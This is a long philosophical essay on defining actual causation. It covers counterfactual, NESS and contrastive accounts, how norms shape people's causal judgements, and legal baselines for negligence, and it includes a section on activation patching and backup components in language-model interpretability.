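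Under one definition, each soldier's shot was a cause of the death. Under the modified definition, each was an indispensable part of a cause. A court could hold both men responsible under either, so the choice between them matters less here than it may seem. The modified definition describes the dependence more accurately, because the death depended on the pair of shots and on neither alone. How much responsibility each man bears is a separate question. Halpern says that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the "right" one, and that the most he can hope to show is that a definition is useful.

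### The hiker and the boulder

Lewis's chains make causation transitive, so if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. Historians reason this way when they trace a war back through a series of crises. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder comes loose above a mountain path, and a hiker sees it, ducks, and walks on unharmed. He would not have ducked without the boulder, and he would not have survived without ducking. By transitivity, the boulder caused his survival, which seems wrong because he would have been safe if it had stayed where it was.

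Let F be 1 if the boulder falls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks, and S be 1 if he survives, with the equations

D = F

S = D or not F

Setting D alone to 0 gives S = 0, but setting F to 0 gives S = 1, whether or not D is held at 1. Under Halpern's definition, the boulder is therefore not a cause of the survival, even though each event in the chain is a but-for cause of the next.

That answer depends on the variables in the model. Suppose we add H, which is 1 if the boulder reaches the place where the hiker's head had been, so that H = F and S = D or not H. We can now hold H at 1 and set F to 0. The hiker sees no boulder and does not duck, but a boulder still arrives and he dies. Under the definition, the boulder's fall is now a cause of his survival. The scenario is implausible, but AC2 permits it, so anyone who uses the definition has to defend the choice of variables as well as the equations.

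Lewis kept transitivity. He argued that these cases feel wrong because boulders generally prevent people from walking on, and we confuse that general truth with what happened on this occasion. Some other apparent failures of transitivity turn out not to be failures. In an example of Douglas Ehring's, Jones puts potassium salts in a fire, the flame turns purple, and the flame ignites something nearby. L. A. Paul replies that the two steps do not share a middle term, because the salts caused the flame to be purple, but the flame's touching the material ignited it. The hiker's case does have a shared middle term, since the boulder caused him to duck and his ducking saved him.

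A similar case is a problem for Halpern's own definition. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly as it would have otherwise. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, reports that most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. In the simplest model, however, Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the train was not on the left-hand track while we imagine that the engineer left the switch alone. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. Halpern can avoid this result by choosing a more detailed model or by adding a condition about what is normal. But the same step, holding the backup inactive, gave the right answer for Suzy.

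### Enough to bring it about

A rival tradition starts from what suffices for an outcome and treats the absence of the cause as secondary. Its best-known test, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, is NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. The left-hand soldier's shot and the prisoner's position were together sufficient for his death, but his position alone was not, so the shot was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the right-hand soldier's shot, and it doesn't require imagining that either soldier held his fire.

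Cases of preemption make it hard to say what "sufficient" means. In one such case, someone poisons a victim, and someone else shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning seems sufficient for her death too, yet it did not kill her. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the NESS test looks formal but does not define sufficiency, and that cases like this one show how much it needs a definition. With suitable equations, the Halpern–Pearl definition counts the shot, but not the poisoning, as a cause of her death.

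Wright replies that the set must be causally sufficient. Every condition in the "if" part of a causal law must actually hold, and causal laws run in one direction, from cause to effect. Wright distrusts attempts to express this in structural equations, which he associates with the counterfactual approach. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) argues that this distrust is unnecessary, because Pearl describes his equations in almost the same terms as Wright describes causal laws. On this reading, BS = SH or BH combines two laws, that the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it and that it shatters if Billy's does. Only the first law applied, because Billy's rock missed. A sequence of laws whose conditions all held therefore leads from Suzy's throw to the shattering, but none leads there from Billy's. We can thus get the right answer about the bottle from NESS without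 asking what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown.

It gives the usual wrong answer about the railway switch, because the flip, the right-hand track and the arrival form such a sequence. An obvious remedy is to add a counterfactual condition, so that an event is a cause only if its absence would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. If the engineer had left the switch alone, that would have brought the train in by the left-hand track, so the flip no longer counts as a cause. Beckers shows that a definition he earlier proposed with Joost Vennekens amounts to this combination. But the condition also excludes Suzy's throw, because if she had held back, that would have been a necessary part of what let Billy's rock hit the bottle. Beckers therefore weakens the condition so that preempting causes count again.

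The two traditions overlap a good deal in practice. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions under which a version of NESS and the Halpern–Pearl definition agree. Every example that Halpern and Pearl had discussed meets these conditions.

### Supposing the cause instead of removing it

In 2025 Holger Andreas and Mario Günther proposed what they call factual difference-making. We start from a description of the situation that leaves open whether the candidate cause C and the effect E occur. We then suppose that C occurs and check whether E follows. In the soldiers example, if we leave both shots open and then suppose that the left-hand soldier fires, the death follows. Andreas and Günther regard this as a real alternative to counterfactual theories because it doesn't require us to imagine the cause absent.

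Beckers disputes this in his 2026 paper by proving that their definition is equivalent to a counterfactual one. Both definitions require that E follows once we suppose C. Theirs adds that E is not settled while C is left open, and the counterfactual one adds that E is not settled when we suppose C absent. The central step of the proof shows that, given the shared requirement, these two conditions are equivalent. If E also followed from C's absence, it would follow whether or not C occurred, so it would already be settled while C was open. Conversely, if E is settled while C is open, it stays settled when we suppose C absent. Beckers also proves that the 2025 definition is equivalent to one that the same authors published in 2024 as a regularity theory, the family to which NESS belongs.

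Two definitions can give the same verdict on every case and still differ about what is more basic. Beckers accepts this in principle, but he points out that Andreas and Günther had argued for their theory mainly from its verdicts on cases, and such verdicts can't be a reason to prefer one of two equivalent definitions. His objection seems right, but Andreas and Günther could still argue that the factual version explains causation better. They would then have to say what makes it a better explanation.

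Beckers also criticizes the verdicts of Andreas and Günther's 2025 definition. The definition lets us leave a backup out of the description only if its presence is more deviant than its absence, for example because it breaks a moral norm. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots someone while her supervisor stands by to shoot if she loses her nerve. The supervisor's readiness to kill is deviant, so we can leave it out, and the trainee's shot is a cause of death. Now suppose a trainee surgeon saves a patient while her supervisor stands by to operate if she loses her nerve. The structure is the same, but we expect a supervisor to be ready to help, so the definition implies that the trainee's operation did not save the patient, which few people would accept. Andreas and Günther's earlier definitions separated preemption from switches by structure alone, and Beckers argues that since they have changed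 their minds about such examples, they cannot treat intuitions about them as fixed data.

Halpern and Pass define causation using counterfactuals but without relying on structural equations. They call A a cause of B if both are true and, for some other true statement C, B would be false if A were false and C still true. C serves the same purpose as the witness set, and A must be minimal, much as in AC3. The definition applies wherever counterfactuals have a meaning, including in Lewis's possible worlds. If C is restricted to conjunctions of simple facts such as "Billy's rock missed", the definition agrees with Halpern's in any structural model.

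The results change when C, the fact held fixed, can be more complicated. For example, "Suzy's rock missed or Billy's rock missed" is true because Billy's did. If Billy had not thrown, one way for this to remain true is for both rocks to miss, and then the bottle would have survived. Halpern and Pass require only that some such way exists in a structural model, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of the shattering.

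Halpern and Pass also describe a case in which the choice between equations and possible worlds matters. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. AC2 requires only that some alternative action would have prevented the explosion. Entering the right code would have, so running away is a cause. With possible worlds, and with C limited to conjunctions of simple facts, we ask what Bob would have entered if he had stayed. If he did not know the code, he would have entered the wrong one, so running away did not cause the explosion. The second answer seems better here, but they think the first would be better if the code had only one digit.

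### Patching one part of a network

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks routinely use the but-for test, and it fails in the same ways. Given some text, a language model scores every possible next word. Its components include neurons and larger units called attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. For a given text, each component produces an activation, a number or list of numbers that later components take as input.

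Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the standard test, activation patching, with a model that has to choose between "is" and "are":

1. Run the model on "The managers" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record the gap between its scores for "is" and "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but replace that component's activation with the stored one and let everything after it recompute.
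4. Compare the gap with the one from step 2.

The change in the gap is the component's indirect effect. A large change suggests the component helps the model track whether the subject is singular. Step 3 is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Researchers can also ablate a component by replacing its contribution with zero or an average value, and the choice of replacement affects the result. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most methods for finding circuits (the parts of a network that together carry out a particular task) build on activation patching. *Failure by Interference* (2025) used activation patching to find the attention heads that help models balance parentheses, after faster approximations had failed to produce circuits that accounted for enough of the models' performance.

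### Missed causes

Mueller argues that testing components one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose that either of two neurons alone would raise a later neuron's activation from 0 to 9, and that both together raise it to 10. Removing one neuron lowers the activation only to 9, but removing both lowers it to 0. Researchers usually keep only the components whose individual effect exceeds some threshold, so they may discard both neurons. Mueller suggests that this could happen when one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help to predict the names of countries. Measuring effects by degree, as Lewis's theory of influence would recommend, does not solve the problem, because researchers still use the threshold to decide whether to keep each component.

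Mueller treats preemption separately. In some networks, one head performs a task and another takes over only if the first is ablated. Mueller says that ordinary ablation will find the first head and miss the backup, but this holds only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensated fully, ablating the first head would leave the output unchanged, and that head would appear to play no part in the task it performed, just as Suzy's throw appears to play no part under the but-for test.

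Testing every combination of components would find them all, but the number of combinations doubles with each component added, so the search soon becomes impractical. A faster remedy is to run the test in both directions. Noising starts from the original text and puts in an activation from the altered text, as in the example with the managers. Denoising starts from the altered text and puts in an activation from the original. When either of two components suffices, noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising one restores the behaviour. When the behaviour needs both, noising one removes the behaviour, but denoising one doesn't restore it. Noising is a but-for test, while denoising is closer to NESS, since it shows what is sufficient to restore the behaviour in the altered text. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods recover every input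 to a component that needs both its inputs or adds them together, but miss some inputs to a component for which either input is enough. The paper proposes combining noising and denoising to recover these as well.

In 2024 Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought that the effects of similar components would often add up, so that each component still made a measurable difference. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence relevant to both possibilities by examining "lesions", sets of attention heads whose removal gives a model a chosen kind of language impairment. In the 50 lesions with two or more heads, removing just one of the heads never produced the impairment, so testing heads one at a time would have found none of these causes.

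If the heads were purely redundant, like two rocks that land together, each would be sufficient for normal performance, and restoring any one of them would repair the model. Across all 54 lesions, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 items correctly with the lesion in place, 8 with every head restored, and only 5.5 with the best single head restored. For larger lesions, only eight heads were restored individually, so a better one might exist. Even so, the results fit pure redundancy less well than they fit a group of heads that each make a small contribution.

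### Steps that matter to each other but not to the output

Transitivity fails in neural networks for much the same reason as in the hiker example. Mueller, following Halpern, notes that transitivity is guaranteed if the first event can bring about every possible value of the middle one and every causal path from the first event to the last goes through the middle one. The hiker's ducking does not meet this condition, because the boulder also affects his survival directly. A neuron in the middle of a network will rarely meet it either, since its neighbours provide many paths around it.

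A circuit that includes only components that affect the output may leave out the steps that explain how an important component became active. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for how the model continues a numbered list included a component that promotes the next item in a sequence, but showed nothing leading into that component. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the component's own activation instead of on the model's output. He found that the first layer detects particular numbers, the second detects sequences of numbers, and the third detects increasing sequences. The search also found components that respond to numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts used rather than how the model counts. However, keeping every local dependence would soon make the diagram too large to understand. Mueller recommends keeping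 some of them, using more varied texts, and making no assumption about whether two components affect each other unless an arrow connects them directly.

### Measuring compensation

Researchers can detect a backup by the method that identified Suzy's throw as the cause, which is to hold the backup at the value it had before anyone intervened. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this with attention heads. Let S be the set of heads that normally performs a task, u a possible backup, and m a measure of how well the model does the task. The paper defines the repair due to u as

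repair(u | S) = m(ablate S) − m(ablate S, freeze u)

Suppose the model normally scores 10, ablating S lowers the score to 8, and ablating S with u frozen lowers it to 5. The repair is the difference between the two ablated scores, which is 3. Ordinary ablation would credit S with 2 points, although S was contributing 5 before u compensated. Someone who plans to delete S to make the model smaller should use the 2, because u will compensate then as well, while someone who wants to know what S was doing in the intact model should use the 5.

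The paper also tests whether the growth in each head's importance after S is removed predicts which heads will compensate. It used four types of head, including some that copy a person's name into the right place in a sentence, with three templates for each. The prediction correlated positively with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases. This is good evidence that compensation follows a pattern, though a positive correlation does not show how much of the lost performance comes back.

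Some compensation comes not from backup heads but from heads that lower the score of whatever word the model is already likely to predict. If researchers ablate a head that raises that word's score, these heads suppress the word less, and part of the lost score returns. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked both kinds of response in Pythia-410M while removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another. As the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, the backup heads contributed more, and the suppression fell almost to zero by the tenth removal.

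The paper also reports an experiment that cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The backup heads had contributed more after full ablation, but in this experiment their average contribution stayed the same or fell slightly. Losing the direct signal therefore does not fully explain why they compensate, and some wider effect of the ablation must also matter.

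*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a single complete ablation cannot show whether another component switches on when the ablated one disappears or responds in proportion to the change in its input, because it would contribute more in either case. Only a partial ablation could distinguish the two. The comparison with preemption fits only a component that switches on, which resembles assassin B, who does nothing unless A fails to shoot. A component that responds in proportion was already active in the intact model, so it is a contributing cause there.

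Some circuits may have no substantial backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that four models use to distinguish living things from objects. In each model, it deleted the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 for reproducing the full model's behaviour, then searched what was left for a replacement. The best replacement scored near zero in all four models. The paper notes that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many connections, or appeared only with other texts or another measure of success. The search also used a fast approximation that scores connections one at a time, so it could have missed connections that back each other up.

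## Choosing the alternative a cause is compared with

Suppose a man drives at 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead of him. He takes a second to react, brakes hard, and hits her. To apply the but-for test, we ask what would have happened if he had not been driving at 80. But "not driving at 80" could mean driving at 50, driving at 79, or staying at home. The table shows the results, assuming the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second.

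| Alternative | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving at 80 (actual) | 57 m | Hits her at 56 km/h |
| Driving at 79 | 56 m | Hits her at 54 km/h |
| Driving at 50 | 28 m | Stops 12 m short of her |
| Not driving | none | No car reaches her |

"Without the cause" is incomplete until someone names an alternative. For example, driving at 80 passes the counterfactual test if the alternative is driving at 50 or not driving at all, but fails if the alternative is driving at 79.

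We also have to say when the alternative begins. Suppose he had been on this road for two minutes. If he had driven at 50 the whole way, he would have been a kilometre further back when she stepped out, and his brakes would not have mattered. Driving at 100 the whole way would have saved her too, because he would already have passed her. To find out how his speed affected his ability to stop, we should keep the car where it was when she stepped out and change only its speed from that moment.

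Lewis's ranking of possible worlds does not settle which speed to compare with 80. Lewis gave little or no weight to approximate similarity, so a world where the man drives at 79 and one where he drives at 50 may be equally close to ours. If they are, it is not true that he would have missed her had he not been driving at 80, because he still hits her in one of the closest worlds.

### Cutting the event out of history

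Lewis answered more directly in the lectures that set out his last theory. He wrote that to suppose an event did not occur, we should imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history", with no fragment or approximation left behind. This excludes driving at 79 as the alternative. It also suits the example of Suzy and the bottle, since we test her throw by supposing that she didn't throw the rock at all, rather than that she threw it a little more gently.

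For the driver, however, the rule removes too much. Driving at 50 also approximates driving at 80, at least compared with staying at home, so the rule removes the whole drive. We then find that the drive caused the collision, but we would find the same for a careful driver who had no chance of stopping, and this doesn't show what effect the speed had.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which Suzy steals a coconut cake from a shop, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have stayed well if she had left with nothing or stolen a Bath bun, but she would have been just as ill if she had paid for the cake. It sounds right to say that her theft of the *coconut cake* made her ill, but wrong to say that her *theft* of the coconut cake did.

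Lewis's earlier theory of events lets us distinguish two events in the shop, one that is essentially a theft and one that is essentially getting a coconut cake. If Suzy would otherwise have bought the same cake, her illness depended on her getting it but not on her stealing it. If she could afford only a bun, she would have bought that instead and stayed well, so the theft was a cause of her illness. Clean excision rules out comparing the theft with buying the cake, because buying it is too similar to what she did.

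Lewis's final theory, which defines causation by influence, does not distinguish between the two events. The theft's influence depends on a range of alterations to it, only some of which would have prevented the illness. Whether that influence is enough to make the theft a cause does not depend on whether a doctor or a shopkeeper is asking. Lewis's defenders can accept this and say that "because she stole a cake" is a true but unhelpful answer to a doctor, who has no interest in how she got it, and a good answer to someone discussing whether her shoplifting has ended up harming her. But the doctor may also want to know whether paying for the cake would have kept her well, and he cannot learn that from a claim that leaves out the alternative.

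### Rather than what?

Cei Maslen, Jonathan Schaffer and Robert Northcott each proposed including the alternative in the causal claim. In Schaffer's version, the full claim is "c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*", where c\* is the baseline and e\* is a different outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* notes that other proposals add an alternative only to the effect or only to the cause.

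When there are no backups, we can test such a claim by checking that c and e occurred and asking whether e\* would have occurred if c\* had. The driver's case gives these results:

- Driving at 80 rather than 50 caused him to hit her rather than stop in time. This is true.
- Driving at 80 rather than 79 caused him to hit her rather than stop in time. This is false.
- Driving at 80 rather than 79 caused him to hit her at 56 km/h rather than 54. This is true.

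The last two claims have the same cause and the same baseline, so the alternative outcome matters too. Similarly, in Suzy's case, stealing the cake rather than leaving with nothing caused her to be ill rather than well, but stealing it rather than buying it did not. We rarely state both alternatives in ordinary speech, and Schaffer holds that the context, or the stress on a word, usually supplies them. Contrastive explanation would not help here, because it concerns why one outcome occurred rather than another, while the difficulty is about the alternative to the theft.

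Maslen used contrasts to reach the same conclusion as Paul, that the two steps in the purple flame example do not form a causal chain. The salts caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow, but the nearby material ignited because there was a flame rather than no flame.

A baseline can also be a whole class of alternatives. Northcott's *Causation and contrast classes* argues that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the alternative outcomes or none of them are. The driver would have stopped in time at any speed up to 63 km/h and hit the pedestrian at 64 or above. "Rather than at some lower speed" is therefore too vague to give an answer, but "rather than at a lawful speed" is precise enough, because he would have stopped in time at any speed up to the 50 km/h limit.

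### The gardener and the Queen

We can use contrasts to assess a causal claim once we have the alternatives, but not to decide which alternatives to consider. Suppose someone's flowers die while she is on holiday because nobody watered them. They would have lived if either her gardener or the Queen had watered them. For both the gardener and the Queen, not watering the flowers rather than watering them caused the flowers to die rather than live. Yet many people say that the gardener caused the death and the Queen did not.

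*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) reports an experiment with the same structure. A factory has a rule that Lauren oils the machines and Jane does not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Knobe asked 35 people about each version of the story, and they rated their agreement from 0 to 6. The average was 3.34, just above the midpoint, for the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown, and 0.37, close to complete disagreement, for the claim that Jane did.

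One response is to build the norm into the definition. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman proposes that x causes y if both occur and y would not have occurred if a default event had. The default is the highest-ranked event in a set of incompatible events that includes x. The gardener's default is to water the flowers, which would have saved them. The Queen's default is to leave them alone, as she did, so her omission is not a cause. The driver's default is presumably to keep to the speed limit.

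This definition gives the answers people expect about omissions, but it seems to give the wrong answer when things go as they should. If the gardener waters the flowers as usual, his default is what he actually did. Taken literally, the definition then implies that his watering did not cause the flowers to live.

### An antidote without a poison

Another argument for defaults comes from structural causal models. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but nobody has poisoned it, and the man survives. Let A be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, N be 1 if nobody adds poison, and S be 1 if the man survives. Then

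S = A or N

and every variable is 1. This has the same form as BS = SH or BH when two rocks hit a bottle together. Suzy's rock helped to break the bottle, but the antidote did not help to save the man. A definition that uses only the equations and the values of the variables cannot treat the two cases differently. Under Halpern's modified definition, for example, the antidote is part of a cause of the man's survival, just as Suzy's throw is part of a cause of the shattering.

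Philosophers call this case bogus prevention. *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation* (Gallow, 2017) proposes to fix the problem by marking some values as defaults and others as deviations from them, an idea Gallow credits to Eric Hiddleston, Ned Hall and Halpern. In Halpern's version, we ignore any imagined situation that is less normal than the actual one. The man's survival depends on the antidote only if we imagine that someone poisoned his coffee, which the rule forbids. But the rule does let us imagine that nobody threw anything, and that is enough to make the shattering depend on Suzy's rock.

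There is also a remedy that does not use norms. We can add a variable T, which is 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison, with the equations

T = A and not N

S = N or T

There was no poison to neutralise, so T is actually 0. If we hold T at 0 and suppose that someone poisoned the coffee, the man dies. The absence of poison is therefore a cause of his survival by itself, and condition AC3, which requires a cause to be minimal, excludes the antidote. The more detailed model includes how antidotes work and gives the right answer without anyone deciding whether poisoning is normal.

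### What people imagine instead

Norms affect which alternatives people think about, even if a theory of causation can do without them. In 1986 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed norm theory, in which an event itself brings to mind the alternatives people judge it against. People find it easier to imagine something routine in place of something exceptional than the reverse. An event seems abnormal when more ordinary alternatives to it come to mind easily.

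An earlier study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky illustrates the pattern. Participants read that Mr Jones was driving home from work when a teenager on drugs drove a truck through a red light and killed him. In one version, he had left work early and taken his usual route. In the other, he had left at his usual time and taken a scenic route. Participants then completed the sentence "if only…" as his family might. Those who read that he had left early mostly wished he had left at his usual time, and those who read about the scenic route mostly wished he had taken his usual one. Changing either the time or the route would have saved him in both versions, but participants mostly chose the change that made his day more normal.

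Knobe and the philosopher Ben Fraser found a similar pattern in judgements about causes. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors must buy their own. Both groups take them, despite her reminders. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem". The receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one, so the but-for test cannot explain the difference.

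The tendency to pick the professor as the cause might come from how often people take pens, but later results count against this. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) describe a version in *Normality and actual causal strength* in which professors were also allowed to take pens, and participants were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In another version, professors were still forbidden to take pens but always did, while assistants never did. Participants still tended to pick the professor.

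Hitchcock and Knobe explain these results with a single scale of normality that combines statistical norms (what usually happens) and prescriptive norms (what ought to happen). When something abnormal occurs, people ask what would have happened if something more normal had occurred instead. If the outcome would have been different, they call the abnormal event a cause. They may never consider what would have happened if the assistant had not taken a pen.

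### Is it only blame?

A simpler explanation is that people wanted to blame the professor and picked the causal statement that let them do so. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe used cases where someone or something violated a norm but nobody was to blame for the outcome. Their study had 3,422 participants, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had philosophy doctorates.

In one story, a hospital patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign a form. The pharmacist signs properly. The doctor signs despite a hospital policy against using the drug for this condition, and the patient recovers without harm. On average, participants rated the claim that the doctor's decision caused the recovery 3.9 out of 7, and the same claim about the pharmacist 2.5. In another story, a machine short-circuits because a red wire and a black wire touch a battery at the same time, although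 the design allows only the black wire to touch it. The average ratings were 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black. The philosophers showed the same pattern in both.

Blame for the outcome cannot explain these differences, because nobody can blame someone for a recovery or blame a wire for anything. The result for the wires is clearer than the result for the doctor and the pharmacist, because the doctor's average rating was below the midpoint of the scale. Participants on the whole did not quite agree that he had caused the recovery, although they rejected the same claim about the pharmacist more strongly.

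Icard and colleagues found a more surprising effect by varying how the causes combined. In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector, which needs two people in some versions and only one in others. Suzy always has permission to be there, but Billy has it only in some versions. The experiment had four such stories, each in four versions, and each participant read only one version. The researchers recruited 480 people and analysed the answers of the 426 who correctly answered two questions about the rule and the mechanism. In a second experiment, they replaced broken rules with unusual events and kept 370 of another 480 participants. The table shows the average agreement, out of 7, that the event that was abnormal in some versions caused the outcome.

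| Kind of norm | What the outcome required | Norm violated | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Both causes | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive | Either cause | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | Both causes | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | Either cause | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Violating a norm raised the ratings when the outcome required both causes, as in the pen study, but lowered them when either cause was enough. If blame explained the pen study, we would expect Billy to get higher ratings for breaking the rule in both cases, or perhaps no difference when either person was enough. Blame does not easily explain why doing something wrong would make him seem less of a cause.

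Icard and colleagues had predicted the reversal from a formula for how strongly an event C seems to cause an outcome:

strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Here P(C) is the probability that someone imagines C happening, which is assumed to be higher when C is more normal. On this account, people sometimes imagine C absent and check whether the outcome disappears, and sometimes imagine C present and check whether it is enough to produce the outcome. If the outcome needs both C and another event A, the necessity of C is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A). If either event alone is enough, the necessity of C is 0, because A would have produced the outcome anyway, and its sufficiency is 1.

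Suppose P(A) is 0.8. When both events are needed for the effect, C's strength is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 if C is normal and P(C) is 0.9. It rises to 0.96 if C is abnormal and P(C) is 0.2. When either event is enough, C's strength equals P(C), so the same change lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2.

The experiments support the direction of these changes but, as the authors acknowledge, do not test whether people reason by sampling imagined situations. Blame or a related motive may play some part, since the rule-breaker's ratings rose less in the one story with a good outcome. Hindsight is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (2021) reports four video experiments in which people also picked norm-violating factors more often as causes of outcomes that had not yet happened.

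### A bias or a part of causation?

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, reply that norms bias people's judgements about causes but are not part of causation itself. They can accept that normal alternatives come to mind more easily and that this affects what people say. Plane crashes are easy to remember, so people may overestimate how common they are, but nobody concludes that the number of crashes depends on how memorable they are. They attribute the problem of bogus prevention to the model, which leaves out what the antidote would do to the poison.

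The experiments cannot settle this dispute, because both sides can explain the ratings. Philosophers respond in the same way, but that does little to settle it, since training may not remove a bias about which possibilities come to mind. The two sides differ more clearly over moral disagreements. Icard and colleagues cite a study in which people with opposing views on abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about what the people in a story had caused. If causation includes moral norms, the participants may have to settle the moral question before the causal one. If norms only bias judgement, the participants could agree about what would have happened in each alternative, and their moral views would give them no further reason to disagree about causes.

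Hitchcock and Knobe defend people's selective use of "cause" on the grounds that it is useful. A student who fails a test would have passed if a lion had eaten her teacher, but it is more useful for her to think about how much she drank the night before. Picking out the abnormal factor usually directs attention to something worth changing. Stopping the assistant from taking a pen would also have left the receptionist with one, but it would inconvenience someone who had followed the rules. In the factory, making Jane oil the machines might keep her from her own work or leave two people unsure whose job it was.

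This is a good reason to mention the professor first, but it does not rule out the assistant's action as a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe say they are not offering an analysis of causation. Both claims are true once the contrasts are stated, because each person's taking a pen rather than leaving it caused the receptionist to have none rather than one. Someone can accept this and still tell the professor to stop taking pens. Blanchard and Schaffer's position therefore seems stronger as an account of what causation is, while Hitchcock and Knobe explain why people would not want to list every cause.

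### Lawful conduct as the baseline

Negligence law openly uses a norm to choose the alternative. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that a court must replace the breach of duty with a particular lawful alternative, rather than only consider what would have happened without the breach. The court in *Barnett* did this when it considered the care the hospital owed. Schaffer suggests that lawyers should state the contrast explicitly. In the driver's case, a lawyer could ask whether driving at 80 rather than 50 caused him to hit the pedestrian rather than stop in time.

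The court uses this baseline because the driver owed the pedestrian a duty to drive lawfully and carefully, but no duty to stay at home. If the court compared his conduct with not driving, it would find that the drive caused the collision even when lawful driving would not have prevented it. If it compared driving at 80 with driving at 79, he could escape liability by showing that a slightly smaller offence would have had the same result. Damages are meant to put the injured person where she would have been if the defendant had done his duty, so the court needs to know what would have happened if he had.

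Suppose the pedestrian had stepped out only 20 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, the driver would still have hit her, at about 37 km/h. At 80 km/h, he would have hit her before he even began to brake. His speeding caused him to hit her at 80 km/h rather than 37, though it did not cause the collision itself. At the lower speed she might have broken a leg, and at the higher speed she might have died. A court that asked only whether the breach caused "the accident" could miss the harm added by the extra speed.

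"Lawfully" can itself be too broad. At 30 km/h, which is also lawful, he would have stopped within 20 metres. This is not a uniform case in Northcott's sense, so the court has to decide which lawful speed to compare with. If driving at 50 would have been careful enough on that road, 50 is the natural choice, because the pedestrian had no right to expect him to go slower. If children were playing beside the road, careful driving might have meant going at 30, and the same evidence about stopping distances would show that his breach caused the collision.

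### Who chooses, and what is left to find out

Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* describes an engineer who says that poor road conditions caused an accident, and a detective who denies this and blames a drunk driver. Both can be speaking truly if the engineer is comparing the actual road with a better one, and the detective is holding the road fixed and comparing the driver with a sober one. But if a good road would have prevented the accident, the detective would be wrong to deny that having a poor road rather than a good one made a difference.

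Philosophers who think that context affects only what is appropriate to say, and not what is true, can treat causation as an objective relation, independent of anyone's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that contrastivists can keep much of this objectivity. A short claim such as "the speed caused the collision" may be true in one conversation and false in another, but the truth of a claim that names both alternatives does not vary. If the definition of causation includes norms, however, causation is only as objective as those norms.

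The driver, the court and a city planner considering a lower limit may each have good reason to choose a different baseline. They cannot choose between baselines by measuring stopping distances, or work out a stopping distance from what the law requires. Once they have agreed to compare 80 with 50, with the pedestrian 40 metres away, they can still disagree about how quickly the driver would have reacted or how well his tyres would have gripped, and evidence about the driver and the car can show who is right.

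## Degrees of causation and the probability that a cause was necessary

Even when everyone agrees on the alternative to compare with, we may only be able to say that the effect might have happened anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on one of Lewis's. A bomb will explode if a Geiger counter next to a radioactive source registers enough clicks within ten minutes. A dial sets how many clicks are needed, and at its present setting an explosion is very unlikely. Someone turns the dial, making an explosion more likely, and the bomb explodes. Turning the dial was a cause of the explosion, but the bomb might have exploded without it, because radioactive decay is a matter of chance and the counter might have registered enough clicks anyway.

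Lewis therefore widened his definition in 1986. An event e depends on an event c if, had c not occurred, the chance of e would have been much less than it actually was. When the chances are 1 with the cause and 0 without it, this definition reduces to the but-for test. He kept the rest of his theory, so a chain of these dependences still links a cause to its effect.

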